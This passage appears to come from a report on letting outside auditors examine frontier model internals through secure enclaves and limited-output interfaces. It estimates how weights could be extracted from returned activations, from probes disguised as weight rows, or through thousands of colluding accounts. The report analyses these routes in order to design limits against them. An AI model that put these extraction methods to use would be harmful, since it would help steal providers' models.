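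That pilot didn't involve activations, but a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain lets auditors capture them, steer the model and read gradients inside an enclave. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a test on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. They work with Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform. With hooks attached, the enclave slowed the model by about a third, compared with 5–7% in normal use. Most of the extra delay came from the hooks making the main processor send instructions to the graphics chip one at a time, because each exchange between the two must be encrypted. Better engineering could reduce this delay, and even the full slowdown is tolerable for an audit.

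An enclave proves which program ran, but it doesn't show whether the program's output reveals the weights. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions, which do arithmetic and can't send data over a network. Least squares needs only arithmetic, so if an auditor could hide the code and take away a large matrix of results, the model's owner couldn't tell that it was the weight matrix W. Their framework avoids this by returning only aggregate scores.

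*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines an enclave with a standard interface for reading signals from inside the model and a controlled output channel meant to limit how much a user can extract. It also presents a formal threat model and three ways to divide trust between the parties. The design relies on enclave hardware that is ready for production, according to the proposal, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

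The proposed interface is meant to expose useful signals without revealing the raw parameters. No interface can do this if users may export unlimited activations from both sides of a matrix, so the provider has to restrict what they export. If the provider reads every result, however, it may learn what the auditor is testing, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people can't fully trust an audit unless the auditor has privacy too. Limiting the size of the results would protect the parameters without anyone reading the results.

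### How much can leave the server?

Limiting how much data the interface returns also limits how many weights a user can recover, because each returned number gives at most one equation. If users can run their own code on the server, the limit has to count bytes instead of numbers, because a 32-bit number can carry two 16-bit weights. A model also often still works well with its weights rounded to 4 bits. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, an exact copy takes 16 gigabytes and a rough one about 4.

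The table estimates what some typical experiments on such a model would return, at two bytes per number.

| Experiment | Numbers returned | Size | Compared with the weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing each of 32 blocks at 100 token positions | 3,200 | 6.4 kilobytes | 0.00004% |
| Probe trained on the server | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes | 0.00005% |
| Scores from 10 probes on 10,000 texts | 100,000 | 200 kilobytes | 0.001% |
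| Activations for training a probe elsewhere, one vector for each of 10,000 texts | 41 million | 82 megabytes | 0.5% |
| Activations for training a larger interpretability tool elsewhere, from 100 million tokens | 410 billion | 819 gigabytes | 51 times as large |

The first three reveal almost nothing about the weights. The last two are legitimate research too, but a size limit high enough to allow the last one would also let a user extract the whole model many times over.

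How much a user can learn about the weights depends on where the activations are read. The 10,000 vectors in the fourth row, read at a single point in the residual stream, give no linear equations for any matrix, because the user never sees both the input and the output of the same computation. If the user could read both for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the same 10,000 texts would provide more than twice the samples needed to recover it. A service could therefore allow bulk reading at a few points in the residual stream and forbid it around individual matrices. Someone could still train a copy of the blocks between two such points, but the copy would not be guaranteed to have the original weights. Researchers who study single neurons or attention heads would have to run their analyses on the server.

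Training the probe on the server is safer, but weights could still leak. A probe and a row of a weight matrix both have 4,096 entries, and the service can't easily tell them apart. Extracting the whole model would take about two million rows disguised as probes.

One person couldn't collect that many returns, but a large group could. If each user may take away a million numbers a month, one user would need about 670 years to collect 8 billion numbers, while a thousand users working together would need eight months. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic involved some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so a provider can't dismiss the risk of users working together, although a service for vetted auditors would be harder to infiltrate. A trillion-parameter model would take the same thousand users 83 years. The same allowance therefore protects larger models better, and auditors may not need a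 larger allowance for them, since a success rate is a single number whatever the size of the model.

A limit protects much less if the user already knows most of the weights. For example, a company might fine-tune an open model by adding a rank-64 matrix to each of its weight matrices. Even for one of the largest matrices in a Llama-3.1-8B block, the secret added matrix would have only about 1.2 million free parameters, little more than one user's monthly allowance.

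A service that lets users steer the model but returns only text leaks the weights slowly. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits of information, so an exact copy of the weights would take at least 7.6 billion tokens. The steerable endpoints that Apollo Research asks for are therefore a much smaller theft risk than bulk activations, though users might do other harm with them. Providers could also add noise, return coarser numbers or limit the number of queries.

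### Has anyone done this to a closed model?

Nobody has publicly reported recovering a closed model's weights from activations that an interface returned. In the closest case, researchers used token scores to extract the last matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage, with OpenAI's permission.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because few outsiders have had the chance to recover weights this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of frontier models as highly limited, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place. Hurel and colleagues say that companies disclose few incidents of any kind.

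The best-known leak was much simpler. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Giving researchers access through an interface with a tight output limit instead would have prevented the leak.

For anyone who can reach the weight file, stealing it takes less work than reconstructing the weights from activations. The file is 16 gigabytes and contains the exact weights. A user who relies on read access has to download about twice as much, needs hook points around every matrix and must check that the inputs have full rank. The service can also log every request under the user's name. But the user doesn't have to break in, and the requests may look like ordinary research. Opening hook points therefore adds little to the risk of theft when a provider guards its weight file poorly,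 but unlimited access to paired activations could become the easiest way to steal the model when the file is well guarded.
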